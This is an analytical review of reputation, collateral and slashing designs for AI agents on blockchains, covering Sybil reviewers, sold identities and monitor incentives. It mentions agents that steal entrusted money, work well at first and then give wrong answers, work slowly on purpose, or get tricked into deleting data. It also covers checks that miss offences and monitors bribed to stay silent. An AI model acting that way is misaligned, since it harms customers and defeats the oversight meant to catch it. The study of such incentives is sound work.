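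The purpose of flagged feedback isn't always clear. On Ethereum, it raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other feedback, as one would expect if operators were praising their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, it lowered them by about 9 points. A program that gives hundreds of agents a score of 70 produces useless reviews, but it may not be intended to promote any of them.

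### Innocent reviewers can share a funder

The most obvious false alarm occurs when two unrelated firms buy their first ether from the same exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency. The exchange will often send ether to both from one wallet, and the test will then treat the firms as a single party. Xiong and colleagues excluded deposits from smart contracts, but exchanges commonly send customers ether from ordinary accounts, and the paper doesn't mention excluding those transfers.

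Platforms create the same problem when they set up wallets for their users and pay the first fees, because the users may be different people with honest opinions. A company might also run automated checks from several addresses without pretending that they are independent. A shared source of money therefore doesn't prove coordination, although the paper's abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

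The entries that cite a payment give a further reason for doubt. On Base, the test flagged 713 of these 770 entries. The paper takes this as a sign that claimed payments mean little, since anyone can type in a transaction number. But 669 of the entries contain a code that leads to an actual x402 payment, nearly always into the escrow contract of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. So roughly 600 or more of the flagged entries cite real payments.

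The reviewers may have copied the codes from other people's transactions, operators may have paid their own agents through several wallets, or many reviewers may have been genuine customers whose wallets got their first funds from the same company. The test can't distinguish these cases. It also flagged the only two payment-backed entries on Ethereum, which are probably the two that Sun and colleagues traced to confirmed payments.

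The test misses some cheating too. Because it ignores money from smart contracts, it leaves out the most suspicious group on Base. One operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The team found this group only through a separate analysis. An operator could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different exchange. Even without fake identities, one reviewer can dominate the record. In Liu's data, a single address wrote 645 of the 980 entries, mostly automated checks of whether agents were online.

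The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall finding for BNB Smart Chain and Base, where the group of 20 reviewers and the near-absence of evidence suggest that feedback is unreliable. The Ethereum figure is less certain. A better estimate would first remove known exchange and platform wallets, then flag only reviewers who also behave alike.

### Later counts, and why they don't show growth

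*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts records on 26 blockchains in August. An edition of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) with data to September 2026 gives a higher number of registrations on 16 blockchains.

| Study | Data up to | Scope | Identities | Feedback entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Early April 2026 | First 10,000 on Ethereum | 10,000 | 980 |
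| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May 2026 | 3 blockchains | 173,473 | 155,300 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August 2026 | 26 blockchains | 386,665 | 527,270 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 September 2026 | 16 blockchains | 530,266 | Not given |

The studies counted differently, so the table isn't reliable evidence of rapid growth. Jin and colleagues report 11,705 feedback entries on BNB Smart Chain in August, compared with 29,444 in the May study. The registry never deletes feedback, so the true number can't have fallen. Jin and colleagues' identity counts for Ethereum and Base are also lower than those from May. They took their totals from a public website's data service, which may leave out some records, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' own logs.

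The August figures, like the earlier study, show that feedback is very unevenly spread. Base had 10.5% of the identities but 79% of the feedback, while BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the feedback.

### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the next version of the standard.

1. Define a single test for whether an agent is active, and hide inactive registrations from searches.
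2. Create a public list of tags that gives each one a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software knows whether a high number is good.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require each entry to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show how many entries do.
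5. Make influence expensive. Reviewers might have to put down a stake that they lose after a successful dispute, or their feedback might count in proportion to what they have paid.
6. Group reviewers by funder or by confirmed identity, and limit the influence of each group. An operator's group could not review its own agent.

Some of what Xiong and colleagues propose already exists outside the standard. One modified version of the contracts limits scores to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test their proposals, and several could cause problems for a record of penalties.

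A median would protect an honest agent from a malicious entry, but it would also hide a real penalty. In the printer example, the median is still 95. A customer who wants to know about breaches needs to see penalties separately, however the registry summarises ordinary ratings. Adding a slashing tag with a standard unit to the list of tags could help.

Requiring a payment for every review would raise the cost of a false entry, but by less if an operator pays its own agent. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, with an average value of 5.5 cents. A payment of that size would raise the cost of a false entry from a quarter of a cent to about 6 cents, but an operator paying its own agent would get the payment back, apart from fees. A strict version of the rule could also exclude penalty reports from the escrow contract, which isn't a customer, unless the standard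 allowed the contract's ruling as evidence.

Requiring reviewers to post a stake has the drawbacks of a claim bond without the prospect of compensation. A firm that reported the $900 printer would risk its money to warn other people, and someone would still have to judge the dispute. Grouping reviewers by funder would also produce the test's false alarms. Honest customers of one large exchange might be counted together as one reviewer, and if the operator had also used that exchange, they might be unable to review its agent at all.

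The team sent its findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. The paper doesn't report what the proposers thought of the six changes or whether they plan to adopt any.

### Searching for a recorded penalty

Xiong and colleagues, Liu, and Sun and colleagues describe no entries recording that an operator lost collateral or that someone proved a violation. They did not search for such entries, so some could exist. The common tags Xiong and colleagues mention concern matters such as trust, quality, availability and the risk of dealing with a contract.

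Their figures include only 20 negative entries on Base by 13 May, very few on Ethereum and none on BNB Smart Chain. If an escrow contract reported a penalty as a negative number, as in the printer example, it would therefore be easy to spot. At least six of the negative entries on Base have the value −10 and the tag "identity", which doesn't suggest a slashing.

A penalty recorded as a zero would be much harder to find. The numbers alone are not enough to determine whether the 2,946 zeros tagged "trade" on Base mean failed trades, broken promises or nothing at all. A failed check in the validation registry would be clearer, but that registry was not yet in use.

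A firm that searched for penalties before hiring a purchasing agent would therefore probably have found none. The firm would have learned very little about the agent from this, because most contracts that could slash an operator are still prototypes and ERC-8004 doesn't require them to report anything.

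## When a good record deserves belief: new identities, sold identities and bounded exposure

A clean record may belong to a careful operator, or to one that recently abandoned a penalised identity. Registering a new identity under ERC-8004 is cheap, and nothing in the standard links it to the old one. A firm that wants to hire a purchasing agent therefore has to decide how to treat an agent with no history.

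### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem for internet forums and auction sites. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

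Cooperation is easy to sustain when nobody can change names, because players can punish whoever cheated in the previous round and treat everyone else well. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players cheat newcomers just often enough that starting again under a new name isn't worthwhile, and newcomers put up with it until they have a history of their own.

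The dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to about

1 − α / (2 − α).

The loss is about 5% if one player in ten leaves each round and 14% if a quarter leave, so it would be larger in a market where agents come and go quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional honest mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as people can change names freely.

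An entry fee could replace the dues, but the right fee differs from person to person. In one of their examples, a dollar is worth a point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a wealthy one. Cheating a cooperative partner gains one extra point, so only a fee of at least $100 would deter the wealthy player. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the poor player can expect to earn at most 10 points, so would not pay more than $10 to join.

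Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each marketplace, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it certified. This suits people better than agents, since one company may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. The certificate would probably have to belong to the operator, and every agent would have to display it. Even then, someone who can set up a new company cheaply could get another certificate.

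### Names that can be sold

An operator can buy a good record instead of earning it, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. Friedman and Resnick mention two models by the economist Steven Tadelis in which names can be sold. In the 1999 model, more skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the 2000 model, owners can sell their names privately, which gives them a reason to behave well until they leave the market.

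A ban on selling identities would remove one reason to behave well. An operator that plans to close next month doesn't need a good record to attract future customers, but it might still protect that record if it could sell it.

The ledger shows when a token changes hands, so a careful customer can give less weight to reviews from before the sale. If all customers did this, a good record would sell for little, and an operator who planned to sell would have less reason to behave well. An operator can also keep the sale off the ledger by selling the private key of the wallet that holds the token, or by selling the whole company.

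### A new model behind an old number

Any business can replace good staff with bad, but an agent's operator can replace everything that determines the agent's behaviour in an afternoon. The operator can rewrite the instructions, switch to a cheaper model or give the agent new tools while keeping the same identity number.

Suppose an agent has 200 ratings that average 95, and its operator switches to a model whose work customers rate at 60. After twenty more jobs, the average is still 91.8. Conversely, an operator that has fixed a fault keeps the penalties the old version earned.

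An operator could publish a hash of the agent's configuration (the model version, instructions, tools and permissions), and reviewers could include the hash in their feedback. Customers could then count only reviews of the current version. But correcting a typo changes the hash just as replacing the model does. If customers ignored all earlier reviews after every update, operators would have a reason to delay safety fixes. The operator might also publish one configuration and run another. A trusted execution environment can help with this if the model runs inside it. If the model runs on another company's servers, even the operator may not know exactly what is running.

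### When a good reputation makes cheating more attractive

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator that can abandon its identity after misconduct. The paper calls the decision-maker "the agent", but the person or company behind the agent collects the money.

The operator's reputation, F, and the maturity of its record, M, are both numbers between 0 and 1. M measures how much recent evidence supports the reputation. Together, F and M determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the operator. The numerical tests use v = √(F × M), so an operator with a perfect reputation but almost no history attracts little business.

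In each period the operator can work honestly or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and decides how much effort to put into quality. Effort costs money now but improves F later. If it steals, it pays the cost of re-entry and continues from a worse position.

The comparison is simplest when reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. Let f be the fee as a share of v, θ the share the operator could steal, K the cost of re-entry, v₀ the business of a new identity, and d the value today of a dollar earned next period. If the operator would work honestly after re-entering, theft pays when

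θv − K + d × f × v₀ / (1 − d) > f × v / (1 − d).

The left side is the stolen money minus the re-entry cost, plus the small income from the new identity. The right side is the value of honest work from now on.

In dollars, the paper's baseline figures could describe a purchasing agent that handles up to $10,000 a month. Its operator earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of a month's money. Starting again under a new identity would cost $500, and that identity would attract $100 of business a month. The table assumes that a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today.

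| | Agent handles $3,000 a month | Agent handles $9,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work from now on | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| One theft, then a new identity | $1,654 | $5,854 |

In this example, theft becomes profitable once the agent handles more than $4,460 a month, so the operator with the better reputation has the stronger incentive to steal. More business makes both honesty and theft more valuable, but the value of theft grows faster whenever θ × (1 − d) is greater than f. Here, θ × (1 − d) is 7% and f is 6%.

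For a more patient operator, who values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, honest work at $9,000 a month is worth $10,800. If the new identity never grows, theft doesn't pay at any level of business. But if the new identity handles $100 a month for a year and then wins back all the old business, theft pays again. The stolen $6,300, less the $500, plus the later income at today's value, comes to about $11,400. Honest work is the better choice only if rebuilding takes at least 15 months.

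Gatta and colleagues also compare two consequences of misconduct. The operator either has to start again with a new identity or keeps the old one, with a lower score but a long record. Theft is generally attractive in fewer situations when the operator has to start again, because the operator loses more. In an open registry, the operator can choose whichever consequence is less severe.

Collateral proportional to the agent's business can remove the temptation. In the example with the less patient operator, a stake of 10% of monthly business would be enough, even if locking it up cost 3% a month. But a larger stake also makes honest business less profitable, and in the model, an honest operator then puts in less effort. Effort also falls as the score rises, since an agent with a near-perfect score gains little from another good review. A longer record raises effort because it makes a high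 score more valuable.

These results depend on assumed figures, and the model does not include chance. Like Hu and Chen's model, it covers only deliberate misconduct. It also assumes that misconduct always damages the operator's position, so an operator that might go undetected would be more tempted to misbehave than the table suggests.

### Limiting the loss if the record is false

*AgentValve* describes a payment protocol that limits how much honest customers can have at risk with dishonest agents, however good those agents' records look. The protocol keeps a network of trust measured in money. If a firm pays an agent $40 and reports that it is satisfied, the firm's trust in that agent grows by $40. A smart contract allows a payment only if the routes from the payer to the payee have enough unused trust.

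Suppose a firm trusts agents A and C for $50 each, and A and C each trust agent B for $10. B is a fraud and creates four more identities, B1 to B4, which it trusts for $1,000 each.

- The firm tries to pay B4 $25. Only $20 of trust leads from A and C to B, so the contract refuses.
- The firm tries again with $15. The contract finds $10 of trust through A and $5 through C, reserves it so that no other payment can use it, and sends the money directly to B4.
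- If the firm reports good service, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the firm now trusts B4 for $15.
- If the firm reports fraud, the reserved trust disappears. Only $5 of trust then leads to B, and the firm's own trust in A and C has fallen to $40 and $45.

The $20 limit can rise only if honest parties extend more trust. B could create a million identities without raising it, because every route to them passes through the same two links.

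In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the exposed amount stayed at the limit. Two simpler rules, which added up everyone's feedback, would have allowed 10,000 times as much. This result follows from the structure of the network, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly.

It is less certain whether honest payments get through. The team built a network from real Ethereum transfers between 1,055 owners of registered agents, treating each transfer as a sign of trust. Only 1.8% of the possible payer–payee pairs were connected by any route. The team then tested 100 payments of up to about $12 between connected pairs. Half succeeded under the loosest limits tested, which allowed up to eight routes of up to ten links each. 44% would have failed under any limits because the network didn't contain enough trust to carry them. Removing the most important link cut off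 almost 12% of the connected pairs.

Nearly all payments succeeded in larger, denser artificial networks. The protocol might therefore work in a mature market, but today it would block most honest payments between strangers. Approving a payment over a single link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, so cost is a smaller obstacle.

Even an honest new service provider starts with no trust and has to buy some from a "TrustRoot", an account that the protocol assumes to be honest. A non-refundable fee of $50 buys $50 of trust. The provider would have to pay $900 to accept a $900 printer order from a stranger straight away. Otherwise it has to begin with small orders and build up trust from satisfied customers.

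The fee equals the amount a provider could steal at one time with its new trust, and honest providers must pay it too. It may exclude poor newcomers and still not deter a wealthy fraud, a drawback that Friedman and Resnick also found in entry fees. The paper doesn't measure how many honest providers would stay away.

The limit also caps the amount at risk at any one moment, not total losses. A patient fraudster can do good work for months, earn more trust from customers and then steal a larger sum, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. If a victim doesn't complain before the deadline, the contract releases the reserved trust as if nothing had gone wrong, and the fraudster can use it again. A longer deadline would help customers who discover fraud late, but it could keep the trust behind honest payments reserved for longer.

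A malicious buyer can also abuse the system by reporting fraud after good service, which destroys trust between honest parties. The damage can't exceed the buyer's payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a route. With a maximum of six links, a buyer that pays honest agents $100 could destroy up to $500 of trust. The buyer's true cost may be lower than $100, since it also receives the services and might get a refund.

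### Cairn, a score that fades

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a shared rating service for agents, tools and data sources, at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). An agent looks up a score before using something and submits a rating afterwards. The ratings are stored in an ordinary hosted database, so users have to trust the people who run it.

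Each rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and has a weight w, normally 1. Cairn keeps two totals, g for good evidence and b for bad, which both start at 1. A rating adds w × s to g and w × (1 − s) to b. Whatever each total contains above 1 halves every three days. The amount of evidence is n = g + b − 2, the confidence is c = n / (n + 3), and the score is

c × g / (g + b) + (1 − c) × 0.5.

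The score therefore stays close to 0.5 when there is little evidence. The table shows an agent that receives ten perfect ratings on Monday and one rating of 0 on Thursday.

| | g | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, after ten perfect ratings | 11 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Thursday, before the bad rating | 6 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Thursday, after the bad rating | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 30 days later, with no new ratings | 1.005 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

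A single hostile review does limited damage, even to an agent with no other ratings, whose score would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. The rapid fading of ratings also helps when an operator changes the model, because ratings of the old version soon stop counting. But ratings for serious breaches fade just as quickly, so after a month without new ratings, an agent that stole from a customer has the same score as a newcomer, without needing a new name. The original rating is still in Cairn's log, but a customer who looks only at the score won't see it.

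Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where agents hired and rated one another. They replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with a 5, which makes scores move away from 0.5 more slowly.

The scores reliably identified agents that always gave wrong answers, as long as other agents still hired them sometimes. Random hiring gave a perfect F1 score of 1.00, and hiring in proportion to reputation gave 0.94. When agents refused to hire anyone below a minimum score, F1 fell to 0.07 because the bad agents no longer received the ratings needed to identify them.

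Agents that worked well at first and then gave wrong answers, a tactic called camouflage, were caught in 95% of cases within the simulated period. Their bad ratings then faded, and other agents hired them again. They were caught again through their scores, but each time only after giving wrong answers to new victims.

Dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority. Once agents that gave everyone else a rating of 0 made up nearly half of the population, the system wrongly flagged almost all honest agents. Detection of colluding groups, whose members praised each other and attacked outsiders, also collapsed once the colluders were no longer a minority. This is a serious weakness wherever one party can easily create many raters, as the ERC-8004 records suggest some have done. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but the simulations don't test how hard it would be to collect thousands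 of keys.

### Can reputation serve as collateral?

Locking up money might seem unnecessary for an operator with a valuable reputation. The operator of the $3,000-a-month agent in the earlier example already does better by working honestly.

If it stole anyway, its customers would lose $2,100, and the damage to its reputation would not repay them. In Hu and Chen's model, compensation also comes from the insurer's stake.

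A contract could in principle hold the identity token, seize it after a breach and sell it to compensate the victims. However, the breach would reduce the token's price just when the victims needed the money. A buyer who still paid a high price might be hoping that customers would overlook the breach. In that case, the contract would be funding the compensation by selling the buyer a record that misleads future customers.

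A newcomer also has no reputation to lose, whereas locked money can deter it from its first job.

### What a customer can check before hiring

The firm can start with the evidence behind the record. A review is more useful if it refers to a payment the firm can find on the ledger and to work that someone other than the operator has confirmed. If the record shows a penalty, the firm should check how the case ended. An agent's popularity is a poor substitute for this evidence. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents and found almost no correlation between its ratings and the agents' popularity scores.

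The firm should then consider the reviewers, starting with businesses it already knows. It should count unknown reviewers who share a funder as one reviewer until it learns more.

To check whether the record describes the agent now on offer, the firm can look for transfers of the identity token and ask when the operator last changed the model, instructions or tools. It can then give most weight to work done since the latest transfer or change. If there is very little, the agent is effectively new, and the firm could sensibly start with a few small orders.

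Negative information is the hardest to check because nobody has to publish it. The firm can ask which contracts are able to slash the operator and search their records directly. It should also look at the operator's other agents, since 58% of the owners in AgentValve's Ethereum network controlled more than one. An ordinary search may miss negative reports. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn by describing a task, the tool or data source used for that task appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its reports were negative.

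## How the designs compare: stakes, rewards and false accusations

A firm that learns little from an agent's record has to rely more on the penalty. The tables compare seven designs, first by how a breach is proven and then by what happens to the money. One of them, *AgentCity*, proposes that agents write the rules of their economy as smart contracts and that their human owners bear the penalties.

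| Design | What counts as proof | Who may report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's validator rules | Two conflicting votes with one validator's signature | Anyone | A fixed program that every computer on the network runs |
| Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI) | A trace that matches the published hashes and the user's receipt | The session's registered user | A trusted verifier |
| Recourse | Signed receipts for the damage and the repair | The customer | Nobody unless someone disputes the claim, then UMA's voters; Kleros if the evidence is weak |
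| Insured Agents | The customer's evidence and the agent's private logs | The customer | The insurer, then a verifier if the customer objects |
| ERC-8210 | Whatever the resolver accepts | The job's beneficiary | The resolver |
| EigenLayer | Whatever the service requires | Depends on the service | The service |
| *AgentCity* | A failed check or an anomaly in the agent's behaviour | Monitoring software or human reviewers | The monitoring software or a panel of people |

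| Design | Who posts collateral | Where slashed money goes | What enters the public record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's validator rules | The validator's operator | Mostly destroyed, with a small reward for the block's proposer | The votes and the penalty | Live |
| VAI | The operator | The user | Hashes, claims and verdicts | Prototype |
| Recourse | The operator or a third party | The customer | Receipt hashes, claims and outcomes | Prototype on a test network |
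| Insured Agents | The insurer, plus the operator's deductible | The customer; the insurer can keep the deductible | The insurer's stake | Design only |
| ERC-8210 | The operator | The customer | Locked sums and payouts | Draft |
| EigenLayer | Stakers | Destroyed, or sent to an address the service chose in advance | Allocations and slashes | Live, with no confirmed slashing for an AI agent |
| *AgentCity* | The agent's owner | Half to a treasury, half to an insurance pool | A hash of the audit trail, a reputation score and the penalty | Prototype |

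These contracts don't have to copy outcomes to ERC-8004, so a customer looking for penalties may need to search each contract's log.

### Adding reputation to the penalty

The basic test of whether a penalty is large enough, q × S ≥ G, leaves out the operator's reputation. Let V be the value of the future business that the operator loses once someone proves a breach. The test then becomes

q × (S + V) ≥ G.

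V includes only business that could not be won back under a new identity, so it may be small. Some blockchains expel validators permanently, but Alston and colleagues point out that the person behind an expelled validator can return under a new identity with the remaining stake. V is also close to zero if customers never hear about the breach.

The table shows the penalty needed to deter a gain of $1,000, using detection rates from the VAI benchmarks.

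| Test | q | Penalty needed if V = 0 | Penalty needed if V = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three benchmarks, original harness | 63.6% | $1,572 | $1,072 |
| The two benchmarks of workplace rules, original harness | 18.4% | $5,435 | $4,935 |
| The same two, with structured records | 59.2% | $1,689 | $1,189 |

These figures are illustrative, because the gain is invented and the calculation assumes that users report every breach. If users reported only half, the penalties in the third column would double. The table suggests that better records can replace much of the collateral. For workplace rules, structured records reduce the necessary penalty by more than two-thirds.

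### Why AgentCity asks for $376,000 to protect $100,000

*AgentCity* uses the same test but takes only a third of the stake after a violation. The operator's stake therefore has to satisfy

stake × 0.33 × q > G.

For a job where a dishonest agent could steal $100,000, the paper sets q at about 80.5% and calculates a stake of $376,259. The stake is so far above $100,000 mainly because the contract slashes only part of it. If the contract slashed the whole stake, about $124,000 would be enough.

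The detection rate depends on which of three checks is used. The first and cheapest compares hashes, the second has three agents repeat the task and vote, and the third is a human review.

| What the agent does wrong | Hash comparison | Two-of-three vote | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Delivers plausible output with the wrong meaning | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
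| Works deliberately slowly | About 0% | 67% | Over 90% |
| Wastes computing resources | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |

The paper uses these rates as inputs to its calculation without giving measurements to support them. It also describes its figures for how many agents would be willing to cheat as assumptions, and leaves calibration to a later experiment. VAI's rates do come from tests, although the tests used simulated tasks.

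The 80.5% applies to output with the wrong meaning. Each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing the problem, so at least one of three notices it 87.5% of the time. The paper lowers this figure to allow for collusion. However, the formula counts a problem as caught if one honest agent notices it, while the contract accepts any output that two of the three approve. If two agents have to object, q falls to about 41% and the stake rises to roughly $738,000. A single objection might be enough if it always led to a human review, but the reviewer would also have to notice the problem.

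The three agents may also miss the same offences. If they all run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the paper's formula gives a q of 48% and a stake of $631,145. If every check misses an offence, q is zero and no stake is large enough to deter it.

An honest operator gets the stake back. At 5% annual interest, locking up $376,259 for a day costs about $52. By the paper's own account, the prototype's smallest stake, worth 38 cents, would deter nobody who could gain more than about 10 cents.

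### False alarms cost money and weaken the penalty

VAI wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of the runs that had none. With a payout of $1,572, these false reports would cost an honest operator about $105 per session if users claimed the payout every time. Most users would not claim over an email they had asked for, but if one in ten did, the cost would still be about $10.50 per session, which is too much for an agent that charges $20 a month.

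False alarms also make honesty less worthwhile, because an honest operator still risks the penalty. Let f be the chance of paying after an honest session. The operator compares its expected penalty for a violation with its expected penalty for honest work, so the test becomes

(q − f) × (S + V) ≥ G.

With V at zero, the penalty needed to deter a $1,000 gain rises from $1,572 to $1,757. At the 18.4% detection rate, it rises from $5,435 to about $8,550. The $8,550 figure is rougher because it combines the 6.7%, which comes from all three benchmarks, with the 18.4%, which comes from only two.

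Structured records raised VAI's false-alarm rate slightly, to 7.4%, but they also raised detection to 79.8%, so the penalty needed falls to about $1,380. The smaller penalty more than offsets the higher false-alarm rate, so false alarms cost an honest operator $102 per session, compared with $118 under the original harness.

*ECO/CPO-DAG*, the design for supply chains, protects honest parties by penalising fewer things. Its contract slashes a company only when the evidence alone shows who is at fault, usually because the company signed two claims that cannot both be true. Suppose a supplier signs that it shipped 100 boxes and the customer signs that 120 arrived. The two signatures don't show which of them is wrong, so the contract keeps the contradiction as evidence and penalises nobody. The paper rejects the simpler rule of blaming whoever signed last, because it would punish an honest customer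 for correcting a supplier's false record.

In trials on a single computer, the software accused nobody falsely. But it doesn't catch a company that always tells the same lie, because the company never contradicts itself. The rule also wouldn't settle the case of the $900 printer if the operator's log gave the price as $190 and the bank's receipt gave it as $900. Two different parties would have signed the conflicting claims, so someone would have to judge between them.

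### An operator that reports itself

Some designs pay a reward to whoever reports a breach. An operator can collect this reward by reporting itself from a second wallet. If the reporter receives a share r of the penalty, the operator loses only

(1 − r) × S.

In the printer example, an expected penalty of $400 was enough to deter a secret commission of $300. But if the contract gives reporters 80% of the $1,000 penalty, the operator can report itself, lose $200 and still make $100. To prevent this, the contract must not pay reporters more than 70% of the penalty.

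This conflicts with compensating victims, who often make the reports. If the firm loses the full $900, it needs 90% of the penalty to cover its loss. Meeting both aims requires a larger penalty, at least equal to the victim's loss plus the operator's gain. Here that is $1,200, of which the firm receives $900 and the contract destroys $300. The operator then has to lock up $300 that no victim will receive.

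Restricting who can file a claim partly prevents operators from collecting their own penalties. In VAI, only the session's registered user can file, so the operator cannot collect the payout for a real customer's session. The operator can still invent customers and drain the reserve through their claims, but if the contract destroyed a quarter of each penalty, draining a $10,000 reserve this way would cost the operator $2,500. *AgentCity* pays the reporter nothing from the slashed stake, which removes the reward for self-reporting but also leaves outsiders with little reason to look for violations.

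### Why rewards alone attract too few monitors

*ECO/CPO-DAG* expects too few monitors to take part, even though an extra monitor benefits everyone who relies on the system. Monitoring costs money whether or not it finds anything, and the paper points out that only the first monitor to report a contradiction is paid for it.

For example, suppose the reward is $500, an inspection costs $1, the violation rate is 1%, and each monitor has a 50% chance of noticing a violation. Four monitors would together catch 94% of violations and earn an average of $1.17 each per inspection. With a fifth monitor, the average would fall to 97 cents, less than the cost of an inspection.

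The verifier's dilemma applies here too: if violations fall to 0.1%, even a lone monitor expects only 25 cents per inspection.

The calculation also assumes that the monitors work independently. If they all run the same program on the same data, they will all miss the same violations. The paper's detection formula takes the number of independent monitors as given, and the paper acknowledges that the formula does not determine how many would find the work worthwhile.

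### How Shelby audits its auditors

A network can pay for each check instead of each violation found, but then it has to make sure the checks happen. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) studies this problem in Shelby, a data storage network proposed by Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto. Companies in the network store pieces of customers' files and audit each other.

1. The network randomly selects a piece of data, and the company storing it sends the other companies a short proof that it still has it.
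2. Each auditor reports a pass or a fail. It earns a small reward for each pass it reports.
3. If most auditors report a pass, the storage company passes that audit. Its pay depends on how many audits it passes.
4. The blockchain randomly selects some of the reported passes and asks the auditor for the proof it received. An auditor that cannot produce a valid proof loses part of its stake.

Without the last step, auditors would do best to report passes without checking anything, and companies would have no reason to store the data. Crystal and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, in their model in which nobody chooses at random. With a large enough penalty in the last step, the only equilibrium is for companies to store the data honestly and auditors to check it honestly.

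The penalty can be modest even if inspections are rare. If the blockchain inspects a share p of reported passes and each pass earns r, making up a pass doesn't pay when the penalty exceeds

r × (1 − p) / p.

According to rough figures from Shelby's engineers, an auditor earns $0.0000005 per pass and the network inspects one pass in 5,000. At those rates, a penalty of a quarter of a cent would be enough, but the network plans one of at least $1,000.

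Deterring an auditor that keeps the proofs it receives but never checks them takes a larger penalty, because an inspection exposes the auditor only if the proof was faulty. The penalty has to be about 5 cents if 1% of proofs are faulty, and about $500 if one in a million is.

The design also limits false accusations. Auditors cannot slash a storage company by voting against it. A low score only leads to further checks on the blockchain, which an honest company can pass. However, a dishonest majority of auditors could still reduce the company's pay.

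The results cover groups of colluding companies only if these make up less than half of the network. Independent confirmation would be useful because Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs and Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which has invested in Aptos.

The same approach could work for agents with objective rules. A contract could pay monitors to search traces for payments above $200, then repeat a few of the searches itself. It would have to pay at least as much for a proven breach as for a clean report, or monitors would lose money by finding a breach. The approach fails for a rule such as "do not mislead the customer" because the contract has no reliable way to repeat the check.

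### Selling silence

A monitor that finds a breach can offer to keep quiet for a payment. If the printer's operator would lose $1,000 and the monitor would receive $200 for reporting the breach, a $500 payment would leave both better off. A larger reward narrows the range of payments that would benefit both, but it also reduces what the operator loses by reporting itself. If the reward were $900, the operator would have to pay the monitor more than $900 to keep quiet, but it could report itself, collect the reward and lose only $100.

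Competition between monitors helps with both problems. If five independent monitors each have the evidence and could each collect $200 by reporting it, the operator has to pay them at least $1,000 in total to keep them quiet. But privacy usually limits how many people see an agent's trace. In VAI, the operator would only need to bribe the single verifier.

*AgentCity* tries to deter bribery by having seven human adjudicators each stake a seventh of the job's value. For a $100,000 job, five of them would have about $71,400 at risk, and the paper concludes that nobody would bribe them to gain less than that. But it calculates the operator's stake by assuming that a dishonest agent could take the full $100,000, which would leave a profit of more than $28,000 after the bribes.

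The bribes might also be much smaller. Slashing an adjudicator requires five of the seven votes, so the two honest adjudicators could not punish the others. The separate watchdog that the paper mentions would have to do so.

### Provoking a breach to collect the payout

A larger payout deters operators but gives customers a stronger reason to trick the agent. Hua and colleagues deliberately allow claims for breaches that the customer provoked. With a payout of $1,572 and a cost of $2 per attempt, tricking the agent is profitable if it works more than about once in 800 attempts.

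Paying the attacker has some merit, because a stranger who tricks the agent may reveal a weakness that a criminal would have used later. Software companies often reward people who find security flaws for the same reason, but they normally decide what each flaw is worth and pay for it once. Under VAI, the same trick could earn a payout in every new session until the operator fixed the flaw or the reserve ran out.

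Recourse pays only for measured damage, which makes the trick less profitable because the customer has to lose something first. But at $3 per lost row, a shop could still profit by filling its database with worthless orders after the last backup, provoking the agent into deleting them and claiming for each one.

### Does the penalty also change what the model does?

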